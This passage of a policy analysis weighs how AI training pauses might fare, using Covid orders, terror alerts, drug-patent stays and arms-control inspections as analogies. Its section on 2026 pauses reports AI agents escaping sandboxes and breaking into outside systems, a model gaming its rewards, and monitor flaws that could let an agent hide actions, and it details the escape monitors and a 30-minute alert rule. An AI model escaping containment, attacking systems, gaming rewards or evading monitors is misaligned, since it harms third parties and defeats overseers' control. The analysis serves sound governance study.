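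Covid had killed more than 26,000 people in Pennsylvania by the time of the vote, so few could deny that there was an emergency. Opponents argued that particular closures were unnecessary, but false alarms did not cause this backlash. Disruption is a better explanation, since the orders had closed businesses and schools, and most renewals of the opioid emergency had met little opposition. Repetition mattered too, because each renewal reminded lawmakers that they had no say in when the emergency would end.

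Partisanship clearly contributed, and Republican lawmakers led the campaign against these powers in most states. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some lawmakers took powers away from governors of their own party.

| State | Governor | Legislature | Change in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Democrat | Republican | Emergencies end after 21 days unless lawmakers extend them |
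| Kentucky | Democrat | Republican | Orders restricting businesses, schools or worship end after 30 days unless lawmakers extend them |
| Ohio | Republican | Republican | Emergencies end after 90 days unless lawmakers extend them |
| New York | Democrat | Democrat | The governor loses a special power to issue new pandemic directives |

In Ohio, lawmakers overrode the veto of Governor Mike DeWine, a fellow Republican. New York is a less clear example, because Governor Andrew Cuomo was also facing accusations of sexual harassment and of concealing deaths in nursing homes. In all four states, the legislature objected to one official deciding alone, month after month, how long the restrictions should last.

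None of these states abolished emergency powers. Three let the governor act quickly at first and gave the legislature control over extensions. If AI pauses provoked a similar reaction, the power to order a first pause might survive while the power to renew it passed to a legislature. That could be a reasonable division, but the legislature might refuse an extension for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and it would have to decide before the deadline even if the tests were incomplete.

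### The colour-coded terror alert

The American terror alert system lost public confidence even though it did not require the public to do anything. President George W. Bush created it in March 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had five levels, from green (low risk) to red (severe). The government raised the national level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and the end of 2003, and never lowered it to blue or green.

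The alerts rarely told people what the threat was or what to do about it. They also had no end date, so an official had to decide that the country was safe enough to lower the level, and would take the blame if an attack followed. In August 2006, British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, and the United States raised its alert for aviation. The alarm was justified, but the level for flights stayed at orange until the system ended in 2011.

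It is hard to say how many of the alerts were false. No major attack took place in the United States during the national orange alerts, but extra security might have deterred one. Most of these alerts were unconfirmed by the definitions used for AI pauses.

Complaints about cost came mainly from those who had to respond to the alerts. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security during an orange alert. Most other people could ignore the colours at no cost, and many did.

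Suspicions of partisanship further damaged trust in the alert system. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that senior colleagues had urged him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 presidential election. He refused and the level did not change, but the story strengthened the belief that the government used alerts for political gain. In 2009, a bipartisan task force reported that the public lacked confidence in the system.

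The US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded terrorism alerts in April 2011. Under the new system, an alert describes a particular threat as "elevated" or "imminent", includes the available details and expires on a stated date unless the department extends it. The department kept all its power to issue warnings. No legislature had to intervene, probably because the alerts had imposed far less on voters than the Covid orders did.

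The new system had the opposite problem. An alert required a credible threat, and by December 2015 the department had issued none. It then added a third, less demanding category, the bulletin, to describe general trends in terrorism. Bulletins also expire, usually after about six months, but for the next four years the department issued a new one each time the last was about to run out. The expiry dates forced officials to review the warning regularly but did not stop it from becoming permanent.

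## The AI training pauses of 2026 and the reaction to them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own AI training for safety reasons. These are direct examples of a training pause, while lockdowns and terror alerts are only analogies. The table lists OpenAI's hold on its largest training run separately because the hold had an additional cause and lasted longer than the company's first pause.

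| | OpenAI, from July | OpenAI, largest run | Anthropic, from about August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The same break-in, plus test results for Astra | Claude models entered outside systems during tests | An agent got onto the internet from a closed training environment | None |
| Evidence at the time | Known incident | Preliminary tests | Known incidents | Known incident | No suspected danger |
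| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cyber tests | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
| What continued | Customer products and other research | Smaller training runs and tests | Lower-risk training | ChatGPT and services for outside developers | Smaller-scale research |
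| Length | Two weeks | Until August 28 | Several weeks | Up to 11 days | At least six weeks |
| How it ended | Stronger isolation and monitoring | New security requirements in place | Most training resumed under a new monitor | Fixes and further security tests | Due to end in January 2027 |

In every case the company itself decided to pause and could restart whenever it chose. It had no reason to evade its own pause or fight it in court, so these cases are weak evidence of how developers would respond to imposed pauses. They are better evidence of how suspicions arise, how long they take to check and how often the danger is real.

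### The Astra finding

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. Engineers checked each kind of task before it resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Work on customer products continued as usual, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

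Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early results were so strong that the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI stopped all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

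The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. The technology journalist Heath (2026) reports another reason for the hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that its unreleased models did not always behave as their developers intended.

This hold is the closest real case to the pauses that treaty drafters have in mind, because the evidence about Astra was inconclusive and the model had not harmed anyone. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model,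 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts then watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

OpenAI had restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it published this conclusion. It did so because the new security requirements were in place and would be sufficient even if Astra was as capable as the company feared. An agency could end its pauses the same way, by lifting each order once the safeguards would be adequate even if the suspicion were true. It would then not need to settle a difficult scientific question before a deadline, but developers of harmless models would also have to pay for the safeguards.

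The tests confirmed a dangerous ability but found no sign that Astra would use it without permission. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. A critic could therefore argue that the hold was needless, although criminals could misuse the same ability and OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. When ordering a pause, an agency would have to state whether it suspected that the model would act without permission or that people would misuse it. Otherwise, the two sides could later disagree about whether the alarm had been false.

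OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company still limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

### Anthropic's unannounced pause

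On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped reinforcement learning for several weeks in the higher-risk simulated environments where its models practise tasks.

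By the end of August, most of this training had resumed with a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a human. Some environments stayed on hold because staff had not yet reviewed them by hand, and others because they needed an updated version of the monitor. Restarting in stages makes a pause less disruptive because the safest work doesn't have to wait for the most doubtful.

The public learned of the pause only when most of it was over. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. By the company's later account, some of its riskier training was probably on hold at the time. The two statements may be compatible, because the pause covered only part of the training. But the late disclosure shows that outsiders can't reliably count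 voluntary pauses, let alone work out what share are false alarms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls, but Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026, Firstpost reports. OpenAI's framework still committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Forlini, although OpenAI had written that commitment itself and could rewrite it.

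### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. Liu reports that an automated alert followed within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

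OpenAI's reason for the wider pause, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is the argument that a run is safe to conduct. Other runs presumably relied on the same assumption, so one run's failure cast doubt on all of them, even though OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. The MIRI draft's power to pause a whole class of runs would suit a case like this.

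Training resumed on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. The original run never restarted. OpenAI chose not to resume from a saved copy of the weights and, according to Liu, planned to replace the run with a new one that included more training against such behaviour.

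News coverage did not always make clear why OpenAI had paused training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The headline could easily lead readers to conclude that those incidents had caused the pause. If the incidents later proved harmless, the pause would look like a false alarm even though it had a different, real cause.

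### A delay without an incident

No incident triggered Anthropic's decision in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay will last "at least six weeks, from November to January" and was not prompted by even a credible concern about an incident.

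*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

A planned delay like this is not strictly a provisional pause, because there is no preliminary evidence to check, so it can't turn out to be a false alarm. This avoids the credibility problem. Waiting before a run starts also costs less than interrupting one, since fewer chips and engineers stand idle. But a planned delay can't replace a provisional pause when evidence of danger appears halfway through a run.

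### Were any of the pauses false alarms?

None of the pauses was clearly a false alarm. Both of OpenAI's general pauses followed real escapes, and the company found and fixed weaknesses during each. Further tests confirmed the suspicion about Astra. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters, so the danger extended beyond a single test.

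Anthropic's brief pause in internal testing had a more mixed outcome. The incidents that prompted it were real but had happened on other organisations' systems. When the company searched records of its own recent tests for similar escapes, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, or restricted environment. It did find configuration errors that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This pause therefore came closest to being a false alarm, though it still exposed faults that needed fixing.

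This record is far better than that of the imaginary agency in the first section, where 84% of pauses stopped a safe run, probably mainly because the companies usually paused after something had already gone wrong. Only the part of the Astra hold that rested on test results is comparable with the agency's pauses. Its success is weak evidence, because even if 84% of such pauses were false alarms, the first one would have a 16% chance of being justified.

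The companies also decided for themselves whether to pause and for how long. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, reported in October that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. An outside body might therefore have extended the pauses or ordered more of them.

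### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also has a rule for much smaller pauses, which could happen far more often than the ones it announces. It applies to reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI describes the steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour.
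3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule stops the work when an alert is unresolved, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not require a pause when results are inconclusive. The stricter rule is workable for OpenAI because a pause may affect only one run or test and last only until staff find an explanation.

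When OpenAI announced the rule, it did not say how often these alerts are false. It has acknowledged that similar monitors in the released version of Astra may sometimes stop legitimate work. In another case, according to IT Brief UK, the company restored limited internal use of a model that had misbehaved, then adjusted controls it had deliberately made too cautious at first.

The share of pauses that are false alarms depends on both the detector and how quickly staff can check alerts. Suppose the system sends 20 top-priority alerts in a month and two are real. If staff can dismiss 15 of the 18 false ones in time, they pause five activities, and 60% of the pauses are false alarms. If they can dismiss only nine, they pause 11 activities, and the share rises to 82%. An agency could reduce its own false alarms by giving a developer a short time to explain a suspicious result before the order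 takes effect, if the danger isn't immediate.

People who want to get on with their work may dismiss an alert too readily. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. In April, the company began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its training environments, during which it found problems in more than 10% of them. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

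When staff wrongly dismiss an alert about a real danger, it counts as a false alarm. This makes the detector look less accurate than it is and may persuade the company to make it less sensitive. Any agency that relied on developers' false alarm figures would need to check a sample of the dismissed alerts itself.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That figure excludes the training time OpenAI lost. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, which Heath calls a "substantial compute tax". Unlike a pause, monitoring continues for as long as the company trains models.

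Anthropic has reported its burden mainly in staff time. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before the July incidents. In November it was moving more than 100 other employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These figures cover the company's whole safety effort, so they overstate the burden of the pauses alone.

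Developers can fix some faults without a pause. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had caused the problem and continued from an earlier copy of the weights. A regulator that could order rollbacks like this one might need fewer pauses, at least for problems that developers catch early.

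Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. Heath had written in August that OpenAI's pause would probably have caused a strong market reaction if the company had been public. Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. Investors might also react differently if a company were ordered to pause while its rivals were free to continue.

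Estimates of how much the delay slows AI vary greatly with what they measure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled how much the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

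Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks relative to its rivals while dangerous AI arrives only a few days later. The rivals carry on, and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. This agrees with Gan's model, in which restraint by one laboratory doesn't slow the race at all. The delay could still make the next model safer and its weights harder to steal, which a forecast of arrival dates doesn't measure. But a pause by one company gives everyone else very little extra time relative to what the company gives up.

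### Employees, critics and the courts

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

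Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. A pause may help a company keep staff it can't easily replace, a benefit the formal models omit because they treat a developer as a single player that always loses by stopping. Employees who support a pause are also less likely to help their employer evade one. Their support might weaken if an agency kept stopping runs they believed were safe.

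Some outside observers were encouraged but wanted companies to do more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. These aims can conflict, because a pause that lasts as long as necessary is hard to predict.

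Others doubted the companies' motives. Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety while both prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting Amodei set the pace when his company was winning the race. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit one's company).

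The pauses were expensive, which counts against the most cynical explanation, that they were a publicity exercise. But the rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that a reputation for caution may also be profitable. The pauses did not satisfy the company's critics in the safety movement. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

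When OpenAI announced its September pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon reports. This warning could make the next pause look like routine caution rather than proof that the last one had failed. It could also lead customers and investors to plan for pauses. Their planning would reduce the disruption, but it might include some of the evasion described in the previous section.

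President Donald Trump was less receptive. In the week of the second pause, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". A president with these views could use the veto that the MIRI draft gives the United States to block the first pause order that affected an American company, before the agency had raised any false alarms.

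On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements supporting a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

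A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with its rivals, but plaintiffs may point to similar pauses at those rivals as a sign of one. The risk of such a claim grows if pauses become frequent and happen at the same time. Government orders would probably reduce this risk, because companies don't need an agreement to stop when the law requires it. In this respect, developers might prefer an imposed pause to a voluntary one.

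Polls suggest that well before 2026, the American public was open to slowing AI. Rethink Priorities estimated in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) that 51% of adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov polls from about the same time, with different wording, found around 60% support. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, 64% wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe, or never.

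All these polls came before the 2026 pauses, so they can't show how the pauses affected opinion. They also asked about a pause or a ban in general. Someone who supports a first pause may feel differently about a fifth, especially if it delays a product they use.

### Have AI warnings cried wolf?

Critics were accusing AI companies and campaigners of raising false alarms long before anyone paused a training run. The three episodes they repeatedly cite are weaker evidence of false alarms than the critics suggest.

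In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passages of text, because it feared people would use the program for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since, because later models were far more capable and still caused no catastrophe.

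OpenAI's defenders reply that the company never predicted a catastrophe from GPT-2. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure whether the decision was right. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common later, with better models. This is still the closest of the three episodes to a false alarm, because OpenAI looked for the danger and did not find it. But the staged release may have prevented some misuse, so "unconfirmed" is probably a fairer description than "false alarm".

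In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory paused. Laboratories went on to release stronger models without a disaster, which many people took as proof that the letter had been wrong.

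But the letter gave no date for a disaster, so it is a mistake to treat it as a failed prediction. Its signatories asked for time to develop shared safety rules, on the grounds that developers could not understand or reliably control their own systems. Other critics, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter exaggerated the power of AI and drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Their objection would still apply even if every later warning about powerful AI came true.

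California's Senate Bill 1047, which responded to similar concerns, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Opponents called the dangers hypothetical and warned that the bill would harm start-ups and freely available software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He still agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

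Because the bill was vetoed, no one can say whether it would have prevented a disaster or, as some opponents predicted, driven companies out of California. Warnings about the harms of regulation can also be false alarms, and governments that hear them repeatedly may learn to discount them.

Defenders of AI warnings have a more general reply, which starts from Grace's point that most unlikely disasters that people warn about can be expected not to happen. The Astral Codex Ten essay adds that if AI becomes dangerous at some unknown level of capability, every warning before that point will seem wrong, however close the danger is. The safety of earlier models therefore gives little reassurance about a much more capable one.

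This defence could excuse any number of failed warnings. It is more convincing when the people giving them state in advance how likely they think the danger is and what evidence would change their minds. The Astra announcement partly met this standard. OpenAI had published its definition of the Critical level in 2023, stated in August 2026 that it could not rule that level out, and reported the result 25 days later. It did not give a probability, so nobody can tell whether it was too cautious or not cautious enough.

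The incidents of 2026 gave campaigners better evidence for their warnings. They had long predicted that AI agents would escape their developers' control and attack other computers, and in July OpenAI's agents did so on a small scale. This was far less serious than the human extinction that some campaigners fear, but it made their warnings harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

The heads of the two leading companies called for a slowdown, and more than a thousand employees asked for a way to enforce one, but Trump still regarded fears of AI as overblown. The response was uneven, unlike in Sawada and colleagues' flood model, where a correct warning raises everyone's trust by the same amount.

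## Using repeated pauses to harass rivals

The companies that paused training in 2026 chose to do so. If a rival could request a pause, it would have a reason to ask even when it saw no danger in the model, because a complaint takes little effort to write and the delay can benefit the rival a great deal.

Suppose that filing a complaint costs *k*, that the complainant gains *b* for each month its rival is stopped, and that checking the evidence takes *T* months. With probability *p* the agency confirms the danger, and the complainant gains a further *W* from the longer restriction that follows. Filing pays when

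*bT* + *pW* > *k*.

A complainant who knows the claim is false (*p* = 0) still profits if the value of the delay (*bT*) is greater than the cost of the complaint (*k*). If a month's delay is worth $20 million and the complaint costs $1 million, a false complaint that stops training for a month earns the complainant $19 million. When that complaint fails, the complainant can file another.

No authority is known to have stopped an AI training run at a rival's request. Companies have used several older procedures to stop rivals, and the record is most detailed for American drug patents.

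### Thirty-month stays on generic drugs

In the United States, the maker of a brand-name drug can delay a cheaper generic copy by going to court. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 set up the procedure:

1. The brand-name company lists its patents on the drug in the Orange Book, a register kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
2. A generic manufacturer that wants to sell its copy before those patents expire certifies that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them.
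3. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless a court rules for the generic manufacturer sooner.

The stay is automatic. The brand-name company does not have to show that it will probably win, and the FDA does not check whether the patents belong in the register.

There is a case for protecting the patent holder while a court decides. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, told the Senate that developing new drugs is risky and expensive (Muris, 2003, in *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*). Without that protection, a company that spent years on a drug could lose much of its market before proving that a copy was illegal.

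But the original law did not limit a company to one stay. As the FTC explained, a brand-name company could list another patent after the generic manufacturer had applied. The manufacturer then had to certify again, and if the company sued again within 45 days, it got another 30-month stay. Brand-name companies had more chances to do this as more generic manufacturers challenged patents. The share of generic applications that sought approval before the patents expired rose from 2% in the 1980s to about 20% from 1998 to 2000.

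The FTC (2002) identified eight drugs for which companies had obtained additional stays, adding 4 to 40 months of delay. By the time of the study, in July 2002, courts had ruled on the late-listed patents for four of the drugs, and each time they found the patent invalid or not infringed. Eight is a small number, but the study covered some of the country's best-selling medicines.

The antidepressant Paxil was among them. The Canadian company Apotex applied to sell a generic version in 1998, and GlaxoSmithKline sued. GlaxoSmithKline then listed more patents and sued over those too, which produced five overlapping stays and held up approval for about 65 months in total. The FTC questioned whether some of these patents belonged in the Orange Book, since they covered only methods of making the drug and companies may not list such patents. The generic went on sale in September 2003.

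The FTC recommended allowing only one automatic stay per drug for each generic application. Congress largely adopted this recommendation in December 2003. A patent listed after a generic manufacturer has applied no longer triggers a stay of that application, and a generic manufacturer that is sued can ask the court to order an improper listing removed.

The reform closed the loophole that GlaxoSmithKline had used, but companies had others. They could list more patents before any generic manufacturer applied, which made the first stay almost certain, or switch patients to a slightly different version of the drug, such as a new dose or a slow-release pill. A copy of the new version needs its own application, which can face its own stay. Improper listings also continued. In November 2023 the FTC disputed more than 100 of them, many for parts of inhalers and injectors.

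For AI pauses, the second tactic matters most. If a pause regime limited the number of complaints about each model, a rival could wait and complain about the next one. The wait would be short, because developers release models far more often than drug companies replace their products.

### Petitions against generic drugs

Drug companies can also file a citizen petition with the FDA. Anyone may submit one to ask the agency to delay or reject an application, for example because a generic might not work the same way as the original. Between 2001 and 2010, brand-name companies filed 68% of the petitions about drugs, and more than three-quarters of theirs targeted generics.

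Most of these petitions fail. The FDA denied 81% of petitions about generic drugs between 2001 and 2010. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) cites a denial rate of 92% for later petitions against generics that were awaiting approval. The FDA's own figures, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, are lower. The agency fully denied 67% of the 124 petitions it resolved from 2008 to 2013 under a law covering pending applications, granted 6%, and accepted parts of another 25%. These counts cover different years and sets of petitions.

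A company can profit from a failed petition if it delays a competitor. The hepatitis C drug Sovaldi earned $7.9 billion in 2014, so three more months without competition would have been worth almost $2 billion at that rate. Few drugs sell that well, but the 2017 article *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* estimated that even a few months' delay can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. It also found that companies tended to file late in the approval process, when a petition could still hold off a competitor. A company with a sincere safety concern would have had reason to raise it earlier.

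Patients, insurers and taxpayers pay for the delay. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate from the University of California, San Francisco that four baseless petitions cost society $1.9 billion, of which government health programmes paid $782 million.

The FDA has worried about companies that petition it repeatedly or ask it to reconsider decisions it has already made, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Citizen Petitions*. In an extreme case, the FTC alleged that ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to protect its antibiotic Vancocin. The FTC did not sue until 2017, and the courts dismissed the case because by then the company was not breaking the law or about to. They never decided whether the petitions had been a sham.

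Congress tried to reduce the delays in 2007. It gave the FDA 180 days to answer petitions of this kind, and barred it from holding up a generic because of a petition unless public health required the delay. The FDA may also dismiss a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue, but a petitioner's purpose is hard to prove. Petitions still rose afterwards, from an average of 27 a year to 34, and those by brand-name companies against generics rose from 9 to 16. The law may have shortened the delay each petition caused, but a deadline alone gave companies no reason to stop filing.

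A high denial rate does not prove bad faith either. If it did, most of the pause orders in the first section's example would look abusive. Timing, repetition and the petitioner's commercial interest are better signs, but they are imperfect because the company that knows a drug best is often the one that profits from it.

### Complaints about cheap imports

American manufacturers can ask their government to investigate dumping, which means selling imports below the price the law defines as fair. The Commerce Department decides whether the price is unfair, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured the domestic industry. Each agency makes a preliminary finding and then a final one. *Measuring Industry Specific Protection* (Staiger and Wolak, 1994) gives a typical timetable of 45, 115, 75 and 45 days for the four steps, or about nine months altogether. If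 both final findings go against the importers, they must pay extra duties.

The investigation itself restricts trade. After a preliminary finding of dumping, importers have to post a deposit or bond against duties they may owe later, and many buyers prefer to avoid the risk. Staiger and Wolak examined every American investigation of a manufactured product between 1980 and 1985 and estimated that a typical investigation, while it lasted, cut imports by roughly half as much as the duties would have.

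Staiger and Wolak also found signs that some industries, which they call "process filers", filed complaints mainly for this effect, while "outcome filers" wanted the duties. They inferred the distinction from patterns of filing and trade, because companies don't announce that they expect to lose. This evidence is therefore less direct than the evidence on drug petitions, where the FDA's denials are on record.

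Imports did not stay low after complainants simply withdrew their petitions, so the harm from a bad complaint may end soon after the investigation does. An AI developer might not recover so quickly, because a rival that passed it during a pause could keep the lead. A pause also stops the whole training run, whereas an investigation only discourages some imports. A process filer would therefore gain more from an AI pause than from an anti-dumping case of the same length.

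### Abusive inspection requests in arms control

Two arms control treaties written in the 1990s allow a member state to demand an inspection in another member's territory. The governments that wrote them worried about frivolous accusations, so they included measures to discourage members from misusing this right.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a state that suspects a violation request a challenge inspection of any site. The state must say what information led to its concern and must refrain from unfounded requests. Afterwards, the convention's Executive Council reviews whether the state abused the right to request inspections.

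The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* is more demanding. Under its Article IV, a request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical data that a state has lawfully gathered itself, or both. The accused state has 72 hours to offer an explanation before the treaty's Executive Council votes.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does not act | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not take place |
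| Vote required | Three-quarters of all members (31 of 41) to block it | At least 30 of 51 members to approve it |
| Deadline after the request | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Grounds for blocking | The request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope | Any |
| Role of the accuser and the accused | Neither takes part in the decision | Both may speak but not vote |
| What an abuser may face | Paying some or all of the cost of the inspection | Paying for preparations, and temporary loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

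The chemical convention's voting rule favours the state requesting an inspection, because 11 council members can save the request by declining to vote against it. This suits a danger that inspectors must catch quickly, since a state could clean up a laboratory in days. The test-ban treaty gives the accused state more protection, because 22 council members can defeat a request by declining to support it. However, a group of allies could use that rule to shield a guilty state.

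The test-ban treaty also limits what a request can achieve. An inspection lasts up to 60 days, and a majority of the council can extend it by at most 70 more if the inspectors ask. The council can also end the inspection early by a majority vote after the first progress report, and no state has to accept two inspections at once. A group of hostile states therefore could not overwhelm a rival with simultaneous requests, though they could make requests one after another.

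None of these rules has been tested in practice. The test-ban treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention took effect in 1997, although the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the right to request one as a key element of the convention's verification system.

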